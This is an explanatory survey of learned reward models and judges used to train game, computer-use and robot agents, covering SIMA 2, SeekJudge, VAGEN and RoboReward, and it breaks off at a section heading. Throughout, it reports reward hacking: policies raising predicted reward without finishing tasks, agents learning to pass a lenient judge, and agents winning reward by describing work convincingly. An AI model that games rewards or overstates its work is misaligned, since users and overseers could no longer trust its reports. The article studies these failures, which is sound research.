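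Vision-language detectors make errors that a policy can exploit. For example, a detector that tends to count unclear evidence as success rewards a robot for leaving the evidence unclear. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained on a vision-language model's verdicts earned increasing predicted reward on a nut-assembly task without ever completing it. *SOLE-R1* (2026) found that when robots failed to learn from general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, the main cause was behaviour that raised the predicted progress without solving the task. The models missed brief events, misjudged objects that were partly out of view, and gave credit for being close to the goal.

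Occasional correct verdicts help only partly. Gupta and Joshi report that using a correct checker on every tenth training step turned the plateaus reported by Egashira and colleagues into delays, but preventing a collapse required a correct checker on every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger.

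## SIMA 2: one model sets tasks and scores another's attempts

SIMA 2 is a Google DeepMind agent that plays 3D video games from the picture on the screen, using a keyboard and mouse. It tries to carry out a player's instructions, such as "Gather the berries". The SIMA Team's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes how the agent practised in unfamiliar worlds while Google's Gemini model supplied both the tasks and the rewards. Gemini therefore provided what chess self-play provides automatically, which is challenges at the right level and a way to score each attempt.

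### What the agent had already learned

The agent is itself a Gemini model, the small Flash-Lite, which the team fine-tuned mostly on recordings of people playing games. Without this training, Flash-Lite completed 3.2% of the test tasks across the ten training environments, and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%. The self-improvement experiments rely on the assumption that a model can recognise good play even if it plays badly.

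The team then trained the agent by reinforcement learning with programmatic rewards. Each task combined a saved game state, an instruction and a function that checked the result. The team excluded ASKA from all this training so that they could test the agent in a game it had never played. ASKA is a Viking survival game in which the player builds a village. An early version had only been available since June 2024, so the game was new to Gemini as well.

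### The three parts of the loop

The first part is the *task setter*, a Gemini model that writes an instruction the agent can probably carry out from its current position in the game. The team can steer the task setter through its prompt, for example by asking for more crafting tasks. The task setter can also receive the agent's scores and set more tasks of the kind the agent fails.

The agent then attempts the task, and a separate Gemini model, acting as the reward model, rates a video of the attempt from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counts as success. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and how directly it did so, so unnecessary actions lower the score. *SIMA 2* (2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the agent, reports that the attempts and their rewards are stored in a bank of experience used to train later generations of the agent. If the reward model scores a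 failed attempt as a success, that wrong score is stored too.

To calibrate the rubric, the team used human judgements of which of two recorded attempts was more successful. It adjusted the prompt so that Gemini's scores agreed with these judgements on a small set of recordings. The Atari experiments used such comparisons to train the reward model's weights, but here they only guided the wording of the prompt.

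Comparing pairs of attempts can show whether the scores rank them correctly, but not what score should count as success. If Gemini gave one attempt 80 and another 60, the scores would match the judgment of a person who preferred the first, even if both attempts had failed. The team also collected success-or-failure ratings, which could help set the threshold, but its account of the calibration mentions only the paired comparisons.

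The reward model has no access to the game's internal records. Commercial games rarely let outside programs read them, and the team wants a method that could eventually work for robots, which have no such records. A program can sometimes detect success from text on the screen, but someone has to write that program for each task, which is impractical when a task setter keeps generating new tasks.

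### A reward function for any task

The SIMA Team describes Gemini's role as a form of *universal reward function*, which provides a reward for any possible task. A system that invents its own tasks needs such a function because it must reward tasks that nobody anticipated. The team cites *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) for the idea, although the phrase had already appeared in *OMNI* (2023). Jeff Clune, who studies systems that keep inventing and learning new tasks, worked on all three projects.

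In *OMNI-EPIC*, a language model writes each task as a Python program for a physics simulator. If the task is to cross a bridge with moving segments, the program builds the bridge, moves the segments and rewards the agent's progress. A language model also writes a separate function that checks the simulator's state to decide whether the agent has succeeded. Faldor and colleagues considered using a vision-language model for this, but found such models too inaccurate in early tests.

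This separates the training reward from the success check. If the task is "run forward", the reward function might encourage speed and natural-looking leg movements, while the success check only tests whether the robot has passed a certain point. The agent doesn't train on the success check, so it has less opportunity to exploit it. SIMA 2 uses one score from Gemini for both.

A universal reward function can score any task, but its scores may be wrong. In a study with 50 participants, the *OMNI-EPIC* success detector matched people's judgments 72.7% of the time. The code-writing approach in *OMNI* requires a program to have access to the world's state. A model that judges video can be used where only the picture is available, as in ASKA.

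### Practice on a fixed set of tasks

The SIMA Team first tested the reward model without the task setter, using a fixed list of ASKA tasks. The tasks included picking up sticks, sleeping in a shelter, approaching a rain collector and opening the menu of a workshop hut. For comparison, the team recorded people who had played ASKA for at least several hours.

At first the agent scored above 50 on less than a quarter of the tasks. After repeated rounds of practice it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score passed that of the human players, although they still did better on some tasks. The report also shows the trained agent recognising a rain collector and putting out a campfire, neither of which it could do before.

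The same Gemini-based reward model produced both the training reward and these scores, so the scores can't reveal reward over-optimisation. Suppose one version of the agent puts out a campfire in half its attempts, scoring 90, and wanders off in the other half, scoring 10, for an average of 50. Another version always walks to the fire and stops beside it without putting it out. If the reward model wrongly gives each such attempt 60, training will favour the second version, and the chart will show an improvement even though the success rate has fallen from 50% to zero.

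The comparison with people has another problem, because the rubric gives higher scores to more direct attempts. A person who looks around before picking the berries may score lower than an agent that heads straight for them, even though both complete the task. So the agent's higher average score doesn't show that it succeeds more often than an experienced player.

Gao and colleagues could detect over-optimisation because they kept a second score out of training. The SIMA Team had a possible second score for ASKA, because it had already compared SIMA 2 with its predecessor, SIMA 1, using programs that detected success from on-screen text, pixel colours and the agent's key presses. Running these programs before and after self-improvement would have shown whether the agent's success rate rose along with its reward. For comparison, people new to the game completed about 32% of a sample of 25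 tasks on their first attempts.

These programs would not have covered every task. Opening a menu changes the text on the screen, but moving closer to a rain collector may not. Human raters could have judged the remaining attempts, as they did in six of the other games, where five people rated each video.

The scripted checks also had errors. For some tasks, the team had tightened them by requiring the text to stay on the screen for several seconds, or by limiting how much the agent could do after finishing. But the agent wasn't training on these checks in ASKA, so it had no incentive to exploit their errors. Disagreements between the checks and Gemini would have shown the team which videos to inspect.

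### Building a shelter

In the second ASKA experiment, the task setter chose what the agent practised, with a prompt from the team to concentrate on skills needed to progress through the game, such as gathering resources, crafting and building. The initial agent struggled with ASKA's crafting menu, which differs from the menus in its training games. The reward model's scores showed this weakness to the task setter, and the agent learned to use the menu after focused practice.

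To test the trained agent, a person guided it with instructions through ASKA's technology tree, the sequence of things a player has to gather and build. The agent got much further than SIMA 1 or the initial SIMA 2, and built a shelter within the one-hour limit.

This is better evidence of real improvement than the scores on the fixed tasks. Building a shelter in ASKA requires the right materials and menu choices, so the game's rules determine whether each step has worked. An agent that only appeared to gather wood would soon get stuck.

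The result also suggests that Gemini gave better attempts higher scores often enough for the agent to learn from them, although many of the scores could still have been wrong.

The test is a limited measure of independent play because a person supplied the plan and the task setter had aimed the practice at the skills the plan required. The team also reports how far the agent got, which doesn't show how reliably it could do so again. Google DeepMind says SIMA 2 is still weak at long tasks that require many steps of reasoning and checking whether a goal has been reached.

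### Practice in generated worlds

The team also ran the loop in Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates a 3D world from a text description or an image. Genie 3 generates each new view as the agent presses keys, without a conventional game program that lists objects and their positions. A script therefore can't look up whether the agent has reached its target, which makes a learned reward model much more useful here than in a game that already has scripted checks.

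The agent practised in urban scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a candy store. The team then tested it in natural scenes, on tasks such as finding a red mushroom. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more, and on most of the test tasks.

The natural scenes test whether the agent has learned more than the layout of particular streets and shops, but not whether it has learned to exploit the reward model, because a trick that works in one place may work in another. For example, if the reward model accepted any attempt that ended with the target in the middle of the picture, the agent could learn to stop ten metres short of a lollipop and then do the same with a mushroom, and its score would rise in both settings.

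Genie 3 introduces another possible source of error. If a mushroom tended to appear in the generated picture after the agent stared at an empty patch of grass, the agent could learn to stare instead of search. The video would show a mushroom, so even an accurate reward model might accept the attempt. The team doesn't report this behaviour, but because it is possible, the Genie results need a check outside the loop. People could watch the videos, although they too would have to decide whether making a mushroom appear counts as finding one.

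### How the loop compares with self-play

The SIMA 2 loop fits the broad definition of self-play, because the agent learns from its own attempts at tasks that a related model sets. It also resembles a method the SIMA Team had used to collect human data. One person, the setter, watched the game and gave live instructions, while another, the solver, controlled the character. In the self-improvement loop, Gemini is the setter and the agent is the solver.

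Adjusting the tasks to the agent's scores, like matching it with an equally strong opponent, can keep practice difficult as the agent improves. But SIMA 2's task setter follows a prompt and receives no reward of its own. In its survey of visual agents, *Vision in the Era of Agents* (2026) describes a later system, GUI0, whose task setter learns from rewards that favour tasks near the limit of the agent's ability.

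When a chess program plays against a copy of itself and one copy relies on a weak trick, the other can win by finding the reply, and the trick stops earning rewards. No part of SIMA 2's loop is rewarded for finding failed attempts that the reward model scored as successes. If the agent learned to stand beside a burning campfire and the reward model scored this as a success, the mistake could continue indefinitely.

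The task setter could make such a mistake harder to notice. It uses the reward model's scores to find weak skills, so a high score for standing beside the fire would make the campfire task look mastered, and the task setter would move on to other tasks. If the reward model instead kept rejecting good attempts at a task, the agent might spend a lot of time practising something it could already do.

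Explorer-Zero, from Liu and colleagues, doesn't use a learned judge, but it requires a world whose state a program can save and compare. ASKA and Genie 3 don't readily allow this.

### Later experiments with similar loops

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's successor to the world generator, with sound, more advanced physics and more natural human motion. More realistic worlds could give agents more varied practice, but they would still need a reliable way to score their attempts.

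Zhou and colleagues had used the same basic loop successfully for web tasks a year before SIMA 2. In *GameBoyWorlds*, Ashok, Shen and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to Game Boy games, with poor results. The open model Gemma-4-31B looked at the screen, proposed a task, attempted it and judged its own attempt.

If the model judged its attempt successful, it practised the task again from a slightly different starting position, which the system produced by pressing a few random buttons. The researchers then trained the model to imitate the practice attempts it had judged successful. They tested it on 500 human-written tasks in ten games, five of which it had not practised. Programs checked each result by comparing screen images, without using the model's own judgments.

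Average success fell from 40.7% to 22.6%. It fell from 38.8% to 8.2% in Pokémon Red, one of the practice games, and from 36.0% to 4.0% in Pokémon Crystal, which the model hadn't practised. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the model often misjudged whether it had completed a task, and so learned from failed attempts that it had counted as successes. They didn't test this explanation separately. The drops were always larger in games that the model hadn't practised, so it may also have become too specialised in the practice games.

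The experiment does not directly replicate SIMA 2, because the agent's own model judged the attempts, whereas the SIMA Team used a separate Gemini model with a calibrated rubric. SIMA 2 had also learned from a large amount of human play before it began to practise alone. The result still shows that a loop with the same basic parts can make an agent much worse, and that a separate check can reveal the decline.

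A model can also be trained in simpler games with programmatic rewards and then transfer its skills to a more complex one. In *Player-1*, Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built sixteen small games in which programs award points for events such as hitting a target or passing a checkpoint. After their 9-billion-parameter model was trained in these games, its success rate on 300 Minecraft tasks rose from 10.5% to 38.3%, although this stage of training didn't include Minecraft.

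Most of the gain came from combat tasks, where success rose from 12.5% to 52.3%, compared with a rise from 6.6% to only 10.4% on resource-harvesting tasks. Five of the sixteen practice games were about combat, so the model may have improved mainly at skills its scripted games exercised. A task setter and a learned reward model could have let it practice harvesting in Minecraft itself, but any errors in the reward model would have shaped what it learned.

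## Computer-use agents trained on a model's verdict instead of scripted checks

Scripts can check many tasks on a desktop computer, so researchers can train one agent on a script's verdicts and another on a judge model's, then compare the two on new tasks. Two studies from 2026 did this with OSWorld, a collection of tasks on a virtual desktop computer, each with its own checking script. The agent trained on the judge's verdicts did about as well as the one trained on the scripts' verdicts in one study, and somewhat better on average in the other. This may be partly because scripts also give wrong verdicts.

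### How scripted checks fail

A checking script compares the result of an attempt with conditions written in advance. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SeekJudge* that a task often has more valid answers than the script accepts, and that nobody could list every acceptable answer to an instruction such as "draw a picture". Scripts also read an application's internal data, so each application needs its own code, and an update to the application can break that code. On live websites, the correct answer can change, for example when a company appoints a new chief executive.

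Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two language models labelled every attempt, and people reviewed 104 of them, including all those where the models disagreed. Of the 150 verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the agent had completed the task, and in 7 the task was impossible or the environment had broken. One agent correctly picked out the five single-book recommendations among a forum's top ten posts, but the script rejected its answer. Another could not display a virtual machine's battery percentage, as its task required, because the machine had no battery.

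The scripts' error rate ranged from 5 of 23 verdicts on WebArena, a set of imitation websites, to none of 24 on WorkArena, which checks records in business software. OSWorld's scripts were wrong on 10 of 57. Dong and colleagues audited only attempts that the scripts had marked as failures, so they didn't measure how often scripts accept failed attempts.

An impossible task only wastes computing time, because every attempt gets the same score and the model isn't updated. A script that rejects a valid method does more harm, because training makes that method less likely whenever another attempt in the group succeeds with a method the script accepts.

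Judges can catch some of the scripts' mistakes. Wan and colleagues ran a judge built on OpenAI's Codex agent over about 1,000 attempts that scripts had already scored. The two disagreed on 71. A person who didn't know the source of each verdict sided with the judge on 48 of these and with the script on 23. Nobody rechecked the attempts on which the two agreed, so the scripts may have made more than 48 errors.

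### From the last screenshot to the whole attempt

DigiRL (for phones) and WebRL (for websites), both from 2024, were early training systems that used learned verdicts. According to *Agentic Reward Modeling* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026), DigiRL's judge received the task and the final screenshot, and WebRL's judge also received the list of the agent's actions.

Neither DigiRL's judge nor WebRL's works reliably on desktop tasks. In tests reported in *Interactive Reward Agent*, DigiRL's judge recognised 64% of successful attempts and WebRL's recognised only one of 171, perhaps because its developers had designed it for the web. The underlying model matters a great deal. When Cui and colleagues gave WebRL's inputs to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it recognised 77% of successful OSWorld attempts by an agent running on the same model and 56% of those by a weaker agent.

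Showing the judge every screenshot can make its verdicts less reliable. Wan and colleagues selected 123 attempts in which a single screenshot settled the outcome, and always gave that screenshot to a small judge model. As they added other screenshots from the same attempt, the share of accepted attempts that had really succeeded fell from 56% to 45%. Adding the same amount of meaningless image noise did not have this effect, so the likely cause is plausible but irrelevant detail rather than the length of the input.

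SeekJudge therefore separates finding the decisive screenshot from reading it. It uses four agents, all running on one 9-billion-parameter model:

- *Condense* compares the screenshots before and after each action and writes a few lines about what changed.
- *Ground* works out what the agent clicked. The raw record may contain only screen coordinates, so it looks at the screenshot and names the button or field at that point.
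- *Seek* reads the resulting text timeline. If the timeline doesn't settle the outcome, it picks a screenshot and writes a question about it.
- *Analyze* answers that question from the one screenshot, without seeing the rest of the attempt.

Seek can run up to eight rounds of questions before it must reach a conclusion. For example, if an agent bought a train ticket at the wrong tariff, Seek could find the tariff page in the timeline and query Analyze about which option the agent had selected.

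The timeline also keeps the input short. For an attempt with 52 images, SeekJudge's largest single request was about 12,000 tokens, compared with 80,000 for CUAJudge, a judge that reads many screenshots at once. Condense and Ground can run while the agent is still acting, which cut the average time per round of interaction during training from 58.5 to 48.8 seconds.

### Seven scores and a reward

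Seek grades the attempt from 0 to 100 on seven points:

- how likely it is that the goal was impossible
- how ambiguous the instruction was
- whether the agent explored as much as the task required
- how many of its steps were redundant
- how reliable the evidence of success is
- how reliable the evidence of failure is
- how much of the goal the agent completed.

A small statistical model turns these grades into one trajectory score. For training, it leaves out impossibility and ambiguity, because they describe the task and should be the same for every attempt in a group.

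Seek also puts every step into one of nine classes, each with a fixed score. Completing part of the task earns 0.15, making a difficult choice correctly earns 0.10, and undoing an earlier mistake earns 0.05. Routine steps score 0. Detours, pointless repetition and ignored error messages cost 0.05, while a harmful wrong action or a false claim to have finished costs 0.15. The reward is:

reward = trajectory score + 2 × average step score

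Suppose an attempt at the ticket has a trajectory score of 0.9 and ten steps. Two steps complete parts of the task, one is a difficult choice, and seven are routine. The step scores add up to 0.40 and average 0.04, so the reward is 0.98. With ten more routine steps, the average would halve and the reward would be 0.94. The step term adds or subtracts at most 0.30.

GRPO applies the resulting advantage to every step of the attempt, whether the step was good or bad. Wan and colleagues also tried crediting each step based on its own score. Success on operating-system tasks fell by 10.0 points with one base model and rose by 10.3 with the other, so they kept the simpler version.

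SeekJudge still depends partly on scripts. Wan and colleagues fitted the statistical model used in training to about 1,000 attempts by the untrained agents, labeled by OSWorld's scripts. In one setting, replacing it with a version fitted to existing judge benchmarks lowered success on new tasks from 38.8% to 36.5%, still above the 30.4% achieved with scripted rewards. Scripts had also supplied the labels for one of those benchmarks, but the replacement was fitted without any attempts by the agent being trained.

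### Scripts and judges compared as rewards

Wan and colleagues trained two base models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, in three OSWorld domains: the Chrome browser, the presentation program Impress, and operating-system tasks. They trained a separate agent for each combination of base model, domain and reward. Two further rewards came from CUAJudge and OS-Themis, an earlier system in which several agents cooperate. Each run lasted 75 updates, and they tested the agent on new tasks every 15 updates. The table gives average success over those five tests, as measured by OSWorld's scripts.

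| Base model and domain | Scripted reward | SeekJudge | CUAJudge | OS-Themis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UI-TARS, Chrome | 12.8% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 10.1% |
| UI-TARS, Impress | 30.4% | 38.8% | 33.5% | 32.5% |
| UI-TARS, operating system | 25.6% | 28.9% | 26.1% | 25.0% |
| Qwen, Chrome | 14.5% | 20.6% | 14.2% | 11.0% |
| Qwen, Impress | 49.3% | 50.1% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
| Qwen, operating system | 26.7% | 24.2% | 20.6% | 25.0% |
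| Average | 26.5% | 29.8% | 24.8% | 24.1% |

Agents trained with SeekJudge scored 3.3 points higher on average than agents trained with the scripted reward, but 2.5 points lower in one setting, Qwen on operating-system tasks. Agents trained with CUAJudge or OS-Themis scored lower on average than those trained with the scripted reward, so replacing scripts with a learned verdict does not in itself improve results.

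The order was reversed on the training tasks, where agents trained on scripts succeeded in about 51% of attempts and agents trained on SeekJudge in about 44%. Each domain had only 12 to 24 training tasks, and each update used eight, so an agent made at least 200 attempts at a typical task. Agents trained on scripts may have learned what those scripts accept, which helps less on other tasks.

SeekJudge's finer scale may also have helped, because it can distinguish between failed attempts, but it can't be the whole explanation. When SeekJudge gave UI-TARS only a yes or no in Impress, success on new tasks was 35.9%, still above the 30.4% with scripts. Success was 33.6% with a graded trajectory score but no step term, and 38.8% with the full formula.

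The lead of 3.3 points is about 2.9 times its standard error. Repeated runs suggest that one run's test result has a standard deviation of about 2.0 points, so the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 2.0 × √2, or about 2.8 points. The average of six such differences then has a standard error of 2.8/√6, or about 1.15 points.

This calculation accounts for chance differences between runs but not for the choice of tasks. The six leads in the table range from −2.5 to +8.4 points, and their spread implies a standard error of about 1.6 points, which weakens the evidence for a general advantage. The operating-system domain had only 12 test tasks, so each task is worth 8.3 points, and SeekJudge's loss there is weak evidence that it performs worse in that domain.

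Sahu and Pandey (2026), in *Teach it to stop, not just to click*, give another reason to distrust single rows of such a table. They repeatedly trained a computer-use agent to correct particular mistakes on imitation websites, and the results varied widely between runs and depending on which data were drawn. They estimate that in experiments this variable, a single-run gain of the size researchers usually publish would have the wrong sign about a third of the time.

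Using scripts for the final evaluation should favour the agents trained on scripts, which makes SeekJudge's lead more impressive. But if the scripts reject valid answers, none of these figures measures exactly how often the agents did what a person wanted.

### Signs of over-optimisation

During training, Wan and colleagues recorded both the judge's verdict and the script's result on every attempt. Over the 75 updates with Qwen, CUAJudge's acceptance rate rose by 30.1 points on average, but success measured by the scripts rose by only 5.1, so the policy was learning mainly to pass CUAJudge. With SeekJudge, acceptance rose by 13.7 points and scripted success by 9.5, a gap of 4.2 points. The gap was smaller with OS-Themis, at 2.9 points, but its agents also improved less.

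Some of SeekJudge's 4.2 points may be good attempts that the scripts wrongly rejected. Even so, its acceptance rate was moving away from the scripted success rate. The runs were short and used no KL penalty, so a longer run could widen the gap. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the other judges, which gave plain yes-or-no verdicts and were not adjusted to the scripts' labels.

*Interactive Reward Agent* reports the second direct comparison, in which the two methods performed almost equally. An agent trained on OSWorld's scripts completed 34.9% of tasks, and one trained on the judge's verdicts about the same tasks completed 34.0%. A third agent, trained on the judge's verdicts about tasks written by a language model, completed 33.5%. The third result matters more for real software than a small lead over scripts, because the judge let the agent practise tasks that had no scripts.

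A judge can also reward single actions before the agent carries them out. *PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reached 36.6% to 36.8% success on web tasks this way, compared with 34.7% when a rule rewarded actions that matched a recorded successful attempt. That rule was a weaker baseline than OSWorld's scripts because it penalised sensible actions that differed from the recording. GPT-5 decided which tasks counted as successes, so the study compares one model's judgement with another's.

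### Judges that inspect the computer after the attempt

Screenshots often don't contain the evidence a judge needs. If the task is to export a presentation as an image, the program's window may look the same whether or not the file exists. In an example from *Interactive Reward Agent*, the media player VLC showed the right display mode but not whether the agent had saved it as a setting. In another case, the agent changed a spreadsheet with a typed command and the window still showed the old numbers, so a judge working from screenshots rejected a successful attempt.

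Of the 321 attempts in the accompanying test set, only 40 involved tasks that a judge could usually assess from the visible interface. Another 192 required inspecting documents, images or other output files, and 89 depended on settings or similar hidden information. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, access to the computer raised accuracy from 78.5% to 86.9%. With that access, the judge accepted only 8 of 169 failed attempts but rejected 34 of 152 successful ones, often because it had proposed the wrong completion conditions or read the instruction too literally.

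*Agentic Reward Modeling* uses a judge, VAGEN, designed to avoid inspection where possible because it takes time. VAGEN starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If those aren't enough, it retrieves earlier screenshots and then, if necessary, runs commands or operates the computer itself. For instance, it can open a shop's order page to check whether an agent bought a book. The summary leaves out the agent's plans because a weak agent's reasoning often contains false statements that could mislead the judge.

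VAGEN's verdicts matched those of OSWorld's scripts on 83.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts and those of human evaluators on 92.9%, so much of its apparent error was error in the scripts. Cui and colleagues then trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on about 6,000 generated tasks, with VAGEN's verdicts as the reward. The agent's success rate on OSWorld rose from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with 30.5% when it was trained with the best of the other judges they tried. They didn't train an agent on scripted rewards for comparison.

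The paper argues that checking a task is easier than doing it, citing Claude Sonnet 4.5, which completed 55.9% of the tasks but judged 83.1% of attempts correctly. These percentages aren't really comparable, because random guessing gives the right verdict about half the time, while random clicking almost never completes a task.

A judge with full access still has to decide where to look, and *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to do this. The trained judge writes a list of checks and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. A second model, the inspector, is kept fixed and operates the computer to investigate the unresolved checks, for at most two rounds. If the task was to add notes to every slide, one slide without notes proves failure and the inspection can stop. In another example, the judge specified which menu contained a presentation setting, and the inspector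 confirmed the setting in two steps. When the request didn't name the menu, the inspector took nine steps and never found the setting.

Training a judge that can inspect the computer is difficult because its own clicks can change the computer's state, and repeating the agent's actions may not recreate the original final state. The judge therefore evaluates each of the agent's attempts only once, and training compares its results across different attempts. The reward is highest for a correct verdict without inspection and lower for a correct verdict after inspection. A wrong verdict is penalized more if the judge didn't inspect the computer, and failing to reach a verdict is penalized most.

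A 4-billion-parameter judge trained this way agreed with scripts on 82.0% of OSWorld attempts, compared with 74.1% when Wang and colleagues blocked inspection. GPT-5.4, prompted to do the same job, reached 81.9%, so the small judge's main advantage on OSWorld was its lower cost. The small judge led GPT-5.4 by more on phone tasks it had not trained on, 77.5% to 64.0%. Both did poorly on unfamiliar web tasks, where the small judge reached 62.8% and GPT-5.4 reached 58.5%.

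Using the trained judge as the reward raised the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in four tries from 43.9% to 47.1%. On tasks that involved several applications, which the agent had not trained on, the share rose from 17.6% to 23.0%. This second result is encouraging but weak evidence, because the agent solved only four more of the 74 tasks (17 instead of 13).

### Design lessons from Microsoft's verifier

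*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, a judge for web tasks built by researchers mostly at Microsoft. About half of the improvement in its agreement with people came from better rubrics. Early versions added requirements the user had never stated, or subtracted points several times for one mistake. Rubrics written with access to the agent's attempt also tended to fit whatever the agent had done, so the final system writes them from the instruction alone.

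Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. For example, a user might ask for organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic ones. The judge then has to check what was in stock before deciding which criterion applies. For each criterion, it selects the most relevant screenshots and compares the agent's claims with them. A separate pass checks for unwanted side effects, such as buying a warranty along with the requested product.

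The verifier grades the agent's conduct and the outcome separately. An agent that finds the right product but meets a login page it has no password for can earn full marks for conduct, even though the user doesn't get the product. Training only on the outcome would penalise the agent for the login page, but if conduct were the only grade used, attempts that left the user with nothing would be rewarded. Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier as a judge but did not train an agent on it.

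### How well judges agree with people

Because simple agreement can flatter a judge that rejects nearly everything, Rosset and colleagues report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two raters each accept half of all attempts, they agree half the time by chance. Agreement on 80% of attempts then gives a kappa of 0.6.

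Their test set, CUAVerifierBench, contains 140 attempts labelled by in-house experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators. The table shows agreement about outcomes. WebVoyager and WebJudge are earlier judges, run here with the models their developers chose.

| Judge | Kappa: in-house, outside | Failures accepted: in-house, outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WebVoyager | 0.31, 0.13 | 45%, 60% |
| WebJudge | 0.44, 0.26 | 22%, 40% |
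| Universal Verifier | 0.64, 0.58 | 1%, 8% |

The outside annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, about as well as the verifier agreed with them. The attempts they labeled are also the fairer test, because the researchers had used the in-house set to develop the verifier. The verifier accepted fewer failures than WebVoyager partly because it uses a newer model. When WebVoyager used the same model, GPT-5.2, it accepted only 10% of the in-house failures but rejected 44% of the successes.

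The Universal Verifier is also strict, rejecting about a third of successes in both sets. Even so, by the reported scores, annotators judged nearly 40% of the attempts it accepted in the set with outside labels to be failures, because successes were so rare in that set.

Human labels are also open to dispute. After seeing the verifier's reasoning, the outside annotators changed 16.6% of their outcome verdicts, nearly always from success to failure. They may have noticed real mistakes or been swayed by the verifier. Rosset and colleagues also re-examined 30 attempts that experts had labelled successes for an older benchmark, AgentRewardBench, and judged 8 to be failures.

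*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) ran the broadest test so far, in which 27 models judged 1,019 of agents' attempts at tasks on websites, phones, Windows and Ubuntu. Three people labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. The models accepted failures far more often than they rejected successes, especially when the agent declared that it had finished. On 284 hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time, and the average was 52%.

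This leniency seems to conflict with *Interactive Reward Agent*, where judges working from screenshots more often erred by rejecting successes. The difference may come from what the judges were given. A judge given only screenshots can miss that a file was saved. Sun and colleagues found that judges also given the agent's account of its work relied on it more than on the screenshots. An agent trained on such a judge's verdicts could get more reward by describing its work convincingly than by doing it.

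Judges that grade individual steps need their own tests. *CUARewardBench* (2025) has labels for 346 key actions. Wan and colleagues built a larger benchmark, CUAStepBench, to test SeekJudge, with a human label for each of the 5,634 steps in 278 attempts. They deliberately kept attempts on which an early version of SeekJudge had been unsure. An independent expert, given the same screenshots and actions as the judges, matched the final verdicts on only 80.9% of the attempts. Of the attempts the expert accepted, 80.3% had actually succeeded, compared with 68.6% of those SeekJudge accepted.

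## Robots trained on visual rewards: more successes and more wrong-object failures

A script can check a computer's files after an agent has finished, but there is usually no similar record of whether a robot opened a drawer. Developers training robots by reinforcement learning have usually had a person score every attempt or written a reward function by hand for each task. A vision-language model that scores the camera's video could replace both. In early 2026, two groups released models for this purpose, RoboReward and Robometer, and robots trained with them succeeded more often. In October, other researchers reported that training with either model also made a robot act on the wrong object more often, and that the usual checks missed this.

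### Making failures from successful videos

A reward model has to learn what failure looks like, but most public robot videos show successes, because people recorded them for robots to imitate. In *ROBOREWARD*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) started with about a million such demonstrations and turned some into examples of failure without filming anything new.

One method creates examples of failure by keeping a robot's video and changing the instruction. For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot on the stove would show partial progress on "place pepper in the shelf", because the robot did move the pepper, but no progress on "clean the pot on the stove". GPT-5 mini describes each video and plans instructions for several degrees of failure, a smaller model writes them out, and GPT-5 mini rejects any that don't fit. The researchers also kept some instructions and cut the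 videos short, for example before the pepper reaches the pot.

Every example has a score from 1 to 5. A 1 means nothing relevant to the instruction changed, and the guidelines give handling the wrong object as an example. A 2 means a small but insufficient change, a 3 means good progress with a major requirement missing, a 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means complete success. The researchers added robot attempts that people had graded, for a total of 45,072 training examples. They then fine-tuned two Qwen3-VL models, one with 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion.

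Training on artificial failures greatly reduced the smaller model's error. On 2,831 test examples with human-checked scores, it was off by 0.85 points on average, compared with 1.08 when trained without the shortened videos and 1.45 when trained without any artificial failures. RoboReward-8B had an error of 0.67, the lowest of the 22 models compared, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.69. However, most of the test examples came from the same process as the training examples, which favours RoboReward. On FailBench, RoboReward-8B did worse than the model it came from.

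### Progress scores and yes-or-no verdicts

Lee and colleagues chose a five-point scale after an experiment with three simulated tasks. They fine-tuned one vision-language model to predict success or failure, another to predict progress on a continuous scale, and a third to predict progress on a five-point scale. They used each model's output as the reward for training a simulated robot arm. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while the success-or-failure prediction worked much worse. The five-point scale did as well as the continuous one, and people can apply it more consistently.

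Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL*, arguing that vision-language models are good at answering questions about images but poor at estimating exact rewards, so developers should ask them only whether the robot succeeded. Their system, VLMeg, shows GPT-5.5 three images: the start of the attempt, the frame that looks most like success, and a reference picture of what success should look like. A video generator fine-tuned on three to five demonstrations produces the reference picture. In a test on closing a faucet, adding this picture raised the accuracy of GPT-5.5's verdicts from 42% to 100%.

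VLMeg beat both RoboReward and Robometer as a reward for training robots from scratch on 12 simulated tasks. The researchers also used RoboReward to train a real robot arm, with a person stepping in to help. RoboReward had trouble distinguishing near-successes from successes, and the robot's success rate didn't rise reliably.

This comparison is inconclusive because VLMeg also rewards the robot at every step for resembling the generated video. Successes were too rare for the robot to learn efficiently from the yes-or-no verdict alone, so VLMeg uses this step-by-step reward, a form of progress score, to guide it. The verdict is still needed to decide whether the task is done, because otherwise the robot could get a high reward by copying the arm's motion without moving the object. Lee and colleagues had less need for step-by-step rewards because their robots started from policies that already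 succeeded some of the time.

### RoboReward on a real robot

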